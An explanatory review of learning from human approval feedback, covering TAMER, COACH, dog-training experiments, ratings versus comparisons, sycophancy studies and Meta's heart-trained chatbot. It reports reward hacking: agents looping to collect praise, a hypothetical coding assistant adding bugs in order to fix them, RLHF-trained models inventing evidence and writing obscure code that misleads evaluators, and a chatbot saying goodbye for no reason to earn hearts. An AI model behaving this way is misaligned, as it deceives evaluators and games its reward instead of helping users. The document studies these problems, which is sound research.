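Here V(s′) is the highest estimate for any action in the new state, α sets how fast the estimate changes, and γ is the discount factor. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes another algorithm that uses feedback as reward. Its trainer gave +0.5 or −0.5, and silence counted as 0. The algorithm learned useful behaviour from consistent feedback and worse behaviour from inconsistent feedback.

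Knox and Stone's TAMER, from 2008, assumes that the trainer has already taken the future into account, so that the label reflects the long-run value of the action. TAMER fits a function Ĥ to the labels by making

sum over labels of [Ĥ(s, a) − label]²

as small as possible, and then takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) in the current state. Fitting Ĥ is the same as fitting a reward model by squared error, but TAMER never adds up predictions over several steps. It acts like an agent with a discount factor of 0, which Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, call myopic. This can work well. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play an Atari bowling game, and every agent ended up scoring at least as well as its trainer had averaged over two games.

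A trainer may also simply mark actions as right or wrong. Griffith and colleagues' policy shaping takes this reading and assumes that each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is good is

C^Δ/[C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ].

With C at 0.8, an action with two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones has a 94% probability of being good. The algorithm multiplies this probability by the one that ordinary reinforcement learning assigns to the action, and rescales the result. The feedback then shapes the agent's behaviour directly, without changing its reward, as *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. The formula treats all disagreement between labels as error. If 60 of 100 labels are "right", Δ is 20 and the algorithm puts the probability that the action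 is good at almost 100%, whereas a reward model would record an approval rate of 60%.

The fourth reading is that +1 reports an advantage, meaning that the action was better than what the agent would do on average. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, built the algorithm COACH on it. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the advantage of each action and change the policy in proportion to it. COACH uses the trainer's feedback f in place of the estimate:

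θ ← θ + α·f·∇π(s, a)/π(s, a).

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises the action's probability fastest. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. COACH uses no reward model. When training runs in real time, COACH also spreads each label over earlier steps and allows for the trainer's reaction time, which is usually between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds.

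MacGlashan and colleagues prove that these updates lead to a locally best policy if the average feedback equals Q(s, a) − v(s), where Q(s, a) is now the true value of the action under the current policy and v(s) is any quantity that does not depend on the action. The trainer can therefore be strict in some states and lenient in others. But the proof requires the size of the feedback to match the size of the advantage, and a +1 or −1 gives only the advantage's sign.

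### The dog experiment

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that a trainer's feedback on an action does not depend on how the agent currently behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They asked each participant to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. They told participants that earlier training had made the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples of each. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

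The participants then gave feedback after every step of three walks, using a slider from −50 to 50. Its marked points included a mild electric shock, scolding, praise and treats, with "do nothing" at zero. The researchers had fixed the dog's movements in advance. The dog behaved as described on the first two walks and always took the detour on the third. The table gives the feedback on the first step of the third walk, which was the same step for everyone.

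| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. The feedback after bad behaviour differed significantly from the feedback in each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Participants gave their feedback on a slider. If they had instead chosen between approval and disapproval buttons according to the sign of that feedback, most would have approved the step from a previously bad dog and disapproved it from the others.

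The result rules out a fixed label for each action, but it does not exactly fit the view that feedback reflects advantage either. An alright dog that takes its usual detour does neither better nor worse than before, so the advantage is zero, yet the mean feedback was −18.3. Participants may have punished the dog for failing to improve after feedback on two walks. They also knew a shorter route existed and may have judged the step partly against that.

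### One reward model for a changing learner

MacGlashan and colleagues use a state with three actions to explain why the sign changes. Suppose the actions have long-run values of 0, 1 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1 for a learner that always takes the worst action, but 1 − 3 = −2 for a learner that always takes the best one. The approval threshold here is the value of the learner's current behaviour, which rises as the learner improves.

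A developer who fits one fixed reward model to both periods gets an average of the two. With equally many labels from each period, squared error gives the middle action a score of −0.5. The worst and best actions get −1.5 and 1.5, so the order and the gaps are still right. But a learner takes the best action mostly after it has learned to do so. Suppose 90% of the labels on the middle action come from the early period, and 90% of those on the best action come from the late one. The scores are then

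middle action: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7,

best action: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.3.

The worse action now has the higher score, and more labels in the same proportions would not correct it.

With binary labels, the result depends on what the trainer does when the advantage is zero. If the trainer stops giving labels once the learner has mastered the best action, and the developer counts silence as 0, the best action averages 0.1 and the middle one 0.8. If the developer ignores silence, the best action has only approvals, so it averages 1 and the right order is restored.

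COACH avoids the averaging because it applies each label to the policy that produced the labelled behaviour. In a demonstration by MacGlashan and colleagues, one of the researchers trained a wheeled robot with both COACH and TAMER. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the simpler ones but tended to forget them as training went on. In one case with TAMER, the trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

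TAMER fails here because it treats feedback as a number to predict. Suppose the rapid rewards had brought the prediction for staying to 10, and the prediction for driving forward was 4. A single reward of 1 is then evidence that 10 was too high, and fitting it can pull the prediction for staying below 4. In COACH, by contrast, any positive feedback makes the action more likely. The demonstration shows how the failure works, but not how often it would happen with ordinary trainers.

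*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to neural networks and to the game Minecraft. This version stores old feedback and reuses it to learn more from each label. It corrects for how much more or less often the current policy would choose the stored actions than the old one did. The correction does not change the label, so praise for an action that was an improvement at the time still counts as praise after the agent has learned something better.

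### Agents that collect praise

Treating praise as a reward causes a different problem when an agent can earn the same praise repeatedly. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people give feedback that allows this. They showed 39 participants 24 different dogs, each taking a single step on a small grid. The dogs had to learn to reach a house by a path without entering a garden. Participants rated each step on a slider from shock to treats, which the researchers coded from −1 to 1.

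One loop takes a dog three steps along the path, two steps through the garden and one step back to the start. A trainer who praises correct steps with 0.5 and scolds wrong ones with −0.5 gives this loop a total of

4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1,

because leaving the garden also earns praise. In the experiment, the average total was 1.20. A dog that wanted only praise would go round and round and never enter the house. The participants did not seem to believe that dogs ignore later rewards, since about nine in ten said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

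In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues analysed these data further and found that 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one such loop. Many had rewarded steps in a way that gave even shorter loops a net positive reward. A group of 16 tended to praise any step onto the path, including steps away from the house, so a dog could collect praise by walking back and forth. Another 15 mostly praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. The loops did not depend on the scale's mix of treats and words. In a second experiment, one group could give only physical rewards and punishments and another only praise and scolding, and nearly nine in ten participants in each group created a loop.

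These loops are also evidence against the pure advantage reading. If γ is 1 and the outcome of a step is certain, the step's advantage equals its true reward plus the change in value from one state to the next. The changes in value cancel around a loop, so a trainer who reported exact advantages relative to one fixed policy would give the loop its true total reward, which is zero or less if walking in circles achieves nothing. The participants' feedback here fits better with the reading that they praised each correct step, although the dog experiment showed that whether a step counts as good can depend on the learner's past.

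Ho and colleagues tested whether people would close the loops once an agent exploited them. They had 180 participants train dogs controlled by real learning algorithms, four that maximised reward and two that treated feedback as evidence about which behaviour the trainer wanted. Participants taught all six to stay on the path, but only the latter two reliably learned to enter the house as well. The reward-maximising learners collected praise along the path. Participants did not give these learners less praise for the steps they were exploiting, and gave slightly more to those that planned ahead.

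All six algorithms learned the task from simulated trainers that gave rewards mainly for reaching the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden. People could therefore have taught the reward-maximising dogs within the time allowed, but they did not find feedback that worked. They might do better with more practice or a clear explanation of how the algorithm learns.

### Which algorithms work under which reading

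A developer may not know in advance which kind of feedback a trainer will give. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, therefore ask which algorithms find a good policy under three kinds: the immediate reward of each step, a 1 for the trainer's intended action and a 0 for any other, and the advantage over current behaviour. They propose a variant of COACH, called E-COACH, which makes two updates at step t of a run:

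e ← e + ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a),

θ ← θ + α·γ^t·f·e.

The trace e adds up the directions that would make each action taken so far more likely, so feedback also affects the actions that led up to it. The factor γ^t gives less weight to later steps. The original COACH leaves it out, so it behaves as if future rewards counted in full. Suppose going left earns 4 now and 10 one step later, while going right earns 10 now. With γ at 0.5, left is worth 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 and right is worth 10, but COACH would learn to go left because it would value left at 4 + 10 = 14.

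| Algorithm | Feedback is the immediate reward | Feedback marks the intended action | Feedback is the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-COACH | Converges | Converges | Converges |
| COACH | Can settle on a worse policy if γ is below 1 | Can settle on a worse policy if γ is below 1 | Should converge |
| TAMER | Fails, because it ignores later rewards | Works with enough exploration | Unknown; had difficulty in a simulation |
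| Q-learning | Converges | Converges | Unproved; worked in a simulation |

In general, E-COACH is guaranteed to converge only to a policy that small changes do not improve, or in some cases to a point where training stalls. For marks on the intended action, Shah and colleagues assume that E-COACH gets close to the policy with the most marks, and prove that this policy is also close to the one the trainer wants.

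The table appears to conflict with the experiments on praise loops, in which people marked correct steps and reward-maximising agents failed, because the two differ in when a run ends. Shah and colleagues add up the marks over an endless run, so an agent that always takes the intended action gets a 1 at every step, and no agent can earn more. In the task with the house, four correct steps end the run and earn 4 in total. The loop earns 4 every six steps for as long as the dog keeps walking, so it soon earns more. A positive constant added to every step likewise rewards an agent for prolonging its run. If the trainer continued to give a 1 for every step the dog stayed in the house, going straight there would earn 6 in six steps, while the loop would earn 4.

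Each proof also assumes that the trainer gives one kind of feedback throughout. Similarly, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee for potential shaping requires fixed potentials, while feedback in real systems changes during training. Of the three kinds of feedback, only the mark on the intended action is naturally binary.

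### Tapering, praise and silence

People tend to give less feedback as an agent improves. This is expected if feedback reflects an action's advantage, since an action that the agent always takes has an advantage of zero. But MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers may also get tired, so they looked for a change in the sign of the feedback instead.

Ho and colleagues measured tapering with a dog whose improvement they had programmed in advance. In the 2015 experiment, 37 participants trained it for eight game days. The dog walked perfectly on the sixth and seventh days, then took the six-step loop on the eighth. Praise for correct steps fell but stayed positive. The loop's total feedback still averaged 0.67, and 24 participants gave it a positive total. In the 2019 paper, another 41 people saw seven perfect days in a row before the loop. Its total averaged 0.19, not significantly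 different from zero, but they still clearly praised correct steps along the path.

The participants' daily ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation of about 0.95 with its programmed probability of choosing correctly, so they knew how good it was. If they had been reporting advantages, they should have stopped praising correct steps soon after the dog mastered the path. Instead, they seem to have praised steps for being correct while gradually trying to wean the dog off rewards. The slider required an answer after every step, so participants could not skip steps to save effort, but a bored participant could still choose a value near zero.

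Whether trainers favour praise depends on what the agent does and how the feedback is counted. Thomaz and Breazeal reported a bias towards positive feedback in people who trained a simulated robot. In the experiment with 24 separate dogs, the average feedback was −0.03, which is almost balanced. This is partly because the researchers chose to show many wrong steps. The average also does not show the generosity of the 16 participants who praised steps along the path in either direction. Arumugam and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Minecraft. Trainers gave mostly negative feedback at the start, when the agent made many mistakes, and almost none once it behaved correctly. The only trainers were two of the researchers, who knew how the algorithm worked.

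A trainer's silence can mean either approval or disapproval. According to Zhang and colleagues' survey, Loftin and colleagues found that some trainers mainly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, some mainly punish mistakes, and some rarely respond at all. Their algorithm, SABL, treats labels as evidence about the right action, as policy shaping does, but also estimates how often the trainer gives each kind of feedback. Suppose a trainer praises 80% of correct actions and punishes 10% of wrong ones. Silence follows 20% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones, so it is 4.5 times as likely after a wrong action and is evidence of a mistake. If a trainer instead praises 10% of correct actions and punishes 80% of wrong ones, silence is equally strong evidence that the action was correct.

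A rule that counts silence as disapproval would suit the first trainer but mislead the agent about the second. Instructions can also change what silence means. Cederborg and colleagues told some people training a Pac-Man agent that their silence would count as positive, and told others that it would count as negative. Zhang and colleagues report that the agent had to interpret silence differently in the two cases to perform well. A developer can therefore make silence more informative by telling trainers how the system will interpret it, provided they read and act on the instructions.

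### From live training to finished answers

A dog trainer sees the same learner many times, intends to teach it, and can adjust the feedback as it changes, while someone who rates a chatbot's answer may see one answer and never learn what effect the label had. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports that even in interactive training, researchers have paid less attention to how users can tell whether their feedback improved a policy than to how agents learn from the feedback. Raters who can't see the system change have less reason to praise small improvements or to gradually withdraw praise.

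A rater can still have expectations, and these could shift the approval threshold as the dog's earlier behaviour did. Suppose people judge each answer against what the chatbot usually writes, and approval follows a logistic curve in the difference in quality, with a scale of 1. If an early version usually writes answers of quality 0, one of its better answers, with quality 1, gets 73% approval. If a later version usually writes answers of quality 3, a typical answer gets 50%. A developer who pools the labels would score the early answer higher, although its quality is lower by 2.

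The developer could still compare answers within each version, because people labelled them under the same expectations. To compare versions, the developer would need shared material, such as a sample of old answers that current raters label alongside new ones. KTO's reference point would not reliably correct for the shift, because it does not necessarily change with people's expectations.

Praise loops are not a danger when each prompt gets one answer and one reward, because the run ends there. They could occur when a system works over many turns and training adds up the approvals. For example, a coding assistant that gets approval for every bug it fixes, and little disapproval for the bugs it introduces, could earn more reward by adding bugs and fixing them than by writing correct code. Giving one label to the finished program would remove that incentive but provide less information about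 individual steps.

The dog experiment's design would also work for written answers. Researchers could show some raters several poor answers and others several excellent ones, apparently from the same chatbot, and then ask everyone to approve or disapprove the same middling answer. They could also vary whether raters are told that their labels will train the system. If the earlier answers affect only the labels of raters who believe they are teaching, the effect comes from teaching. If they affect the other raters' labels too, expectations alone move the threshold for approval, and labels from ordinary users would shift as products improve.

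## Experiments with people judging language-model answers

Two people judging the same language-model answer often disagree. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human judgments of 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated individual answers from 1 to 7, considering accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Thirteen others compared the answers in each pair and could call them equal. Four workers judged each item.

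Bansal and colleagues measured agreement on the comparisons by checking the majority verdict of three workers against the fourth worker's. A match scored 1, and a case where only one verdict was "equal" scored one half. The average score was 62.7%. This is low, because a worker who always answered "equal" would have scored about 65%, given that about 31% of the majority verdicts were "equal". On the single ratings, the fourth worker differed from the average of the other three by 1.08 points.

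Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, also found weak agreement between workers. They had two experienced workers judge each answer to 30 prompts and asked them to search the internet for evidence on its claims. The two workers' overall scores had a correlation of 0.25 for one set of answers and 0.35 for another. For informativeness, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.16.

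Averaging the scores of more raters would largely remove the effect of this kind of disagreement if it is random. When two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.3, the averages of two groups of ten raters have a correlation of about 0.81. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each label is a random draw whose average equals the preference of the whole population. It calls this assumption the "wisdom of the crowd", a phrase taken from Francis Galton's account of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. Galton could check the average guess against the ox's measured weight, but an average of approval labels shows only what people approve, so a developer needs other evidence to know whether they approve correct answers.

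### Scores that barely change

In their main experiment, Chang and colleagues asked 59 workers to question chatbots about topics they had heard of but did not know well. In 641 tasks, the worker scored one answer at a time from 1 to 5. In 695 others, the worker chose the better of two answers shown side by side. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used a webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

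Chang and colleagues then tried to predict the single-answer scores with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Its inputs were the lengths of the question and the answer, and measures of how the worker had read the answer. The predictions explained only about 5% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.05). The inputs did not include the words of the answers, so a predictor that used them might explain more.

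Chang and colleagues give two reasons why the scores are hard to predict. First, some workers generally score higher than others, which amounts to a different approval threshold for each person. Adding raters averages this out if the developer assigns them to answers at random. Second, workers rarely changed their score within a session. Someone who gives every answer a 4, or approves every answer, provides no information about which answer is better, so the developer learns less than the number of labels suggests. These workers may have seen little difference between the answers, since the chatbots were competent and the topics unfamiliar.

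Only repeated labels on the same answer can test whether a rater is consistent, since steady scores could come from different answers. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, described below, has no repeated labels because each evaluator saw a question only once, to prevent them from improving by seeing it again.

Chang and colleagues also asked workers in the single-answer tasks whether the current answer was better than the previous one. The workers preferred the current one 70% of the time. Some of this may be sincere, because a follow-up question can bring the worker closer to what they wanted to know. If the workers were merely favouring whatever they had read last, asking more workers would still give 70%. The developer could correct for this habit if it were equally strong for all answers, as with constant flip rates.

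### Ratings against comparisons

Bansal and colleagues turned their ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer in each pair as the winner. These matched the direct comparisons for 40.6% of the pairs. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% the two methods produced opposite winners. If the ratings and comparisons had been unrelated, they would still have matched in about 33% of pairs. When both methods produced a winner, it was the same answer about two thirds of the time.

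Different people did the rating and the comparing, so some of the mismatch comes from ordinary disagreement between raters, and these figures don't measure how often individuals contradict themselves. Bansal and colleagues also had workers rate two answers shown side by side, and for 58% of pairs the outcome differed from the one given by the separate ratings. Without a second round of separate ratings, we can't tell how much of the 58% comes from seeing the answers together.

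Workers' explanations suggest that the judging format changes what people look for. In one example, workers who compared two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull. Workers who rated the answers separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. If people apply different criteria in the two formats, hiring more of them would give a more precise measure of each set of criteria but wouldn't remove the difference.

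The evaluation format also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to produce a larger set of ratings and comparisons, and fitted a reward model to each kind. They used each model to pick the best of 64 answers, and people judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over unselected answers, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers separately, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5.0 for the one trained on ratings. A developer who evaluates a system with the same kind of label used in training may therefore overestimate its advantage.

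Ratings produced ties in 41% of pairs, compared with 31% for comparisons, and approval labels would produce even more. About 80% of the answers were rated above the midpoint of 4, so if people approved every answer above the midpoint, both answers would get +1 in at least 60% of pairs.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, study theoretically when comparisons are better than ratings. In their model, an answer's average rating is h(r), where r is its true reward and h is an increasing function that represents human bias. In their main example, h(r) = r² for rewards between 0 and 1. Two answers with true rewards of 0 and 0.1 have average ratings of 0 and 0.01. The gap between the ratings is a tenth of the gap between the true rewards, so with the same noise a developer needs about 100 times as many ratings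 to detect it.

They contrast these ratings with comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend on the true rewards without bias. In the hardest cases with r² bias, the loss from choosing a worse answer shrinks no faster than n^(−1/4) with n ratings, but as n^(−1/2) with n comparisons. Halving the loss therefore takes at least 16 times as many ratings, but only 4 times as many comparisons.

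Ji and colleagues then give comparisons the same bias, so that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(h(r₁) − h(r₂)). For two answers, they prove that the number of ratings needed is less than v/4 times the number of comparisons, where v measures the variance of the noise in a rating. Fewer ratings than comparisons are therefore needed whenever v is at most 4, and a v of 4 would mean very large noise for scores between 0 and 1. This result is partly due to the model's scale, since h(r) also lies between 0 and 1 and people in the model therefore prefer the best possible answer to the worst only 73% of the time.

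Approval labels carry less information than the numerical ratings in this theorem. Suppose approvals and comparisons follow the same logistic curve, and two answers lie 0.1 above and 0.1 below the approval threshold. People approve the answers 52.5% and 47.5% of the time, and prefer the better one 55% of the time. Telling the answers apart with equal confidence takes four times as many approval labels as comparisons. Each comparison requires reading two answers, so approval labels take only twice as much reading. If a comparison instead combines the random errors of two separate judgments, the two methods require about the same reading.

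Ji and colleagues take the practical success of comparisons as a sign that they carry less bias and noise than ratings. Chang and colleagues' data give some support to the claim about noise. Their random forest predicted 64% of paired choices correctly, whereas an R² of 0.05 with normally distributed scores corresponds to guessing correctly whether a score is above average about 57% of the time. In the smaller experiment with 30 prompts, two workers' comparisons had correlations of 0.35 and 0.39, slightly higher than those of their overall scores. But comparisons were also hard to predict, since a language model trained only on the text of the answers predicted only about 55% of the paired choices.

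None of this shows that ratings are more biased than comparisons about the answers themselves. To settle that, a study would need to have people both rate and compare the same answers, and then check which answers are better. Ji and colleagues also assume that bias never reverses the order of two answers on average. If people reliably prefer the worse answer, that assumption fails, and neither ratings nor comparisons will identify the better one.

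### Answers that agree with the user

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to answers that take their side. They used four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In each case, other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had not. In two experiments, 804 and 801 people imagined being the poster and read a reply that either defended or criticised the poster's behaviour. In a third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

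Participants rated the quality of the agreeing replies 0.64, 0.90 and 0.46 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7 in the three experiments, an increase of roughly 9% to 15%, and were more willing to use the system again. But the agreeing replies also made people 25% to 62% more convinced that they were right, and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

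Participants did not give approval labels, but we can estimate from their ratings how large the effect on such labels could be. The confidence interval in the third experiment implies that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points within each group. If ratings are roughly normally distributed and half of the people would approve a critical reply, about 63% would approve an agreeing one.

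For a developer who wants advice that helps people see their own part in a dispute, these are output-dependent flips that favour agreement. More raters would not remove them, because the experiments already averaged over hundreds of people, and Cheng and colleagues found no participant trait, such as personality or attitude to AI, that significantly changed the preference.

The third experiment is weaker evidence that people undervalue good advice. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had good reason to rate it lower. In the first two experiments, the criticism at least matched the verdict of the Reddit users.

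None of the experiments included a neutral reply, so they don't show whether agreement raised the ratings or criticism lowered them. Cheng and colleagues report that people often read supposedly neutral replies as agreement. All the participants were in the United States, and people elsewhere may expect a different kind of advice.

The second experiment also provides evidence that the threshold moves. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Participants rated the quality of identical replies 0.64 points higher when they believed a person had written them. If all the answers in a dataset come from a known AI system, this shift affects them all and does not change their order. If raters see human and AI answers labelled as such, the shift favours the human ones. Hiding the source would correct this bias, but adding more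 raters would not.

### Wrong answers that people accept

Interpersonal advice is hard to check, so *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known correct answers. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 freelancers hired through Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, enough to read perhaps a fifth of the passage, and earned twice as much if they were correct. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

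Wen and colleagues compared small, seven-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning. For the questions, they tried one reward model fitted to people's judgments of single answers and another fitted to comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. A pilot had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

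| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, single-answer judgments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last two columns estimate ν, the rate of mistaken approvals, on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators had the same instructions and time limit throughout, so ν depended on the outputs. Lack of effort does not explain the rise in ν, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's.

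The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests they wrote themselves. In one case, a trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3% of the full set. On the questions, approval of wrong answers rose about as much when the reward came from comparisons as when it came from judgments of single answers.

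Later work casts doubt on the training results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs in the code made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims. In the LessWrong version of the critique, they do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. An earlier summary on the same site describes their own evidence as not comprehensive.

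The table is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. It is still evidence about the evaluators, because bugs in training would affect which answers they saw, but they still approved those answers. Even before reinforcement learning, they approved 30% to 47% of the wrong answers in the table.

### Where approval tracks correctness

Before reinforcement learning, the students judged 69% of programs correctly. The evaluators of the questions were right only 57% to 59% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. Having ten minutes and being able to run the program probably helped the students, although they also had more relevant training. Cheng and colleagues' participants did not simply reject criticism. In the live chats, they rated the critical chatbot about 5 out of 7 on average, since an increase of 0.46 points over its rating amounted to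 9%.

Across programs, the correlation between one evaluator's approval and actual correctness was 0.49, so approval was evidence that a program worked. The correlation between two evaluators' approvals was higher, at 0.63. If their mistakes had been independent given a program's correctness, this correlation would have been only 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. The evaluators must also have been responding to some other shared cue, such as whether a program passed a few simple tests.

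These two correlations also give an estimate of how much extra raters would help. If a is each rater's correlation with correctness and b is the correlation between raters, the average of n raters has a correlation with correctness of

a/√(b + (1 − b)/n).

With a at 0.49 and b at 0.63, this figure is 0.60 for ten raters and never exceeds 0.62. If b were 0.24, the figure would be 0.87 for ten raters and would approach 1 as more joined. On this task, a developer would gain more from raters who use different tests than from more raters who all use the same simple ones.

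Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often than the models trained on the imperfect rewards. Approval may therefore be more reliable for judging a system trained on something else than for judging one trained to win approval. However, this comparison comes from the same experiments that Chandna and colleagues criticise.

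## Approval labels in deployed products

A company with a popular product can collect approval labels from millions of people who use it for their own purposes. It can also randomly assign users to different versions and see which version gets more approvals. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a code editor, have published accounts of how they used or studied such labels. The accounts contain much more about what users approved than about whether it helped them.

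### Meta's hearts

Han and colleagues chose the heart over the thumbs-up partly because it was more strongly associated with later use of Meta's chatbot. After adjusting for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, they found that people who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point larger share of answers that day had 8% higher odds of using it in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But people who already like a chatbot may both press hearts and come back, so this association does not show that answers that receive hearts make people return.

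The reward model learned from data that counted silence as 0, but it still predicted hearts well. On 5,000 later conversations, it had an 85% chance of scoring a random answer with a heart above a random answer without one. Han and colleagues also used it to score answers from ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average score was compared with the change in how often users gave hearts in live tests, and the correlation was 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, but allowing for chance, the true correlation is probably above 0.8. The team had not trained any of the ten directly on hearts, so this test could not show what would happen if a chatbot were trained to get high scores from the reward model.

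The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts, while the weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Users got one of the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in live heart rate | Helpfulness score | Messages with "bye" | Safety violations | False refusals |
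|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% | 12.7% | 14.6% |

With a million prompts each, the baseline version received about 1,000 hearts and the other two received about 1,100 and 1,280. The 95% intervals for the increases over the baseline are 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent although one person may send many.

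Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, but differences between scores can be interpreted. The version with the largest weight scored 0.25 lower than the baseline on average. If the gap were 0.25 on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry model would predict that annotators prefer the baseline's answer 56% of the time.

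The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

### Why the chatbot learned to say goodbye

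Users often give a heart as they close a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, so farewells received higher scores. The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, this version answered with a farewell every time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

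The live rate of hearts rose along with the learned reward, whereas in the usual case of overoptimisation, the learned reward rises while the quantity it should predict falls. The reward model predicted its label well, but the label partly recorded that a conversation was ending, so training rewarded ending conversations.

The reward model may have overestimated how many hearts a farewell adds. Most farewells in the data came when users were already leaving, so the model had few examples of mid-conversation farewells and could have attributed hearts to the farewell that came from the user's decision to leave. More data would reduce this error. The chatbot that wrote the logged answers received mostly the same text as the reward model, so among conversations with similar text, whether the answer contained a farewell was largely chance. Comparing enough of these conversations would show the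 farewell's own effect on hearts.

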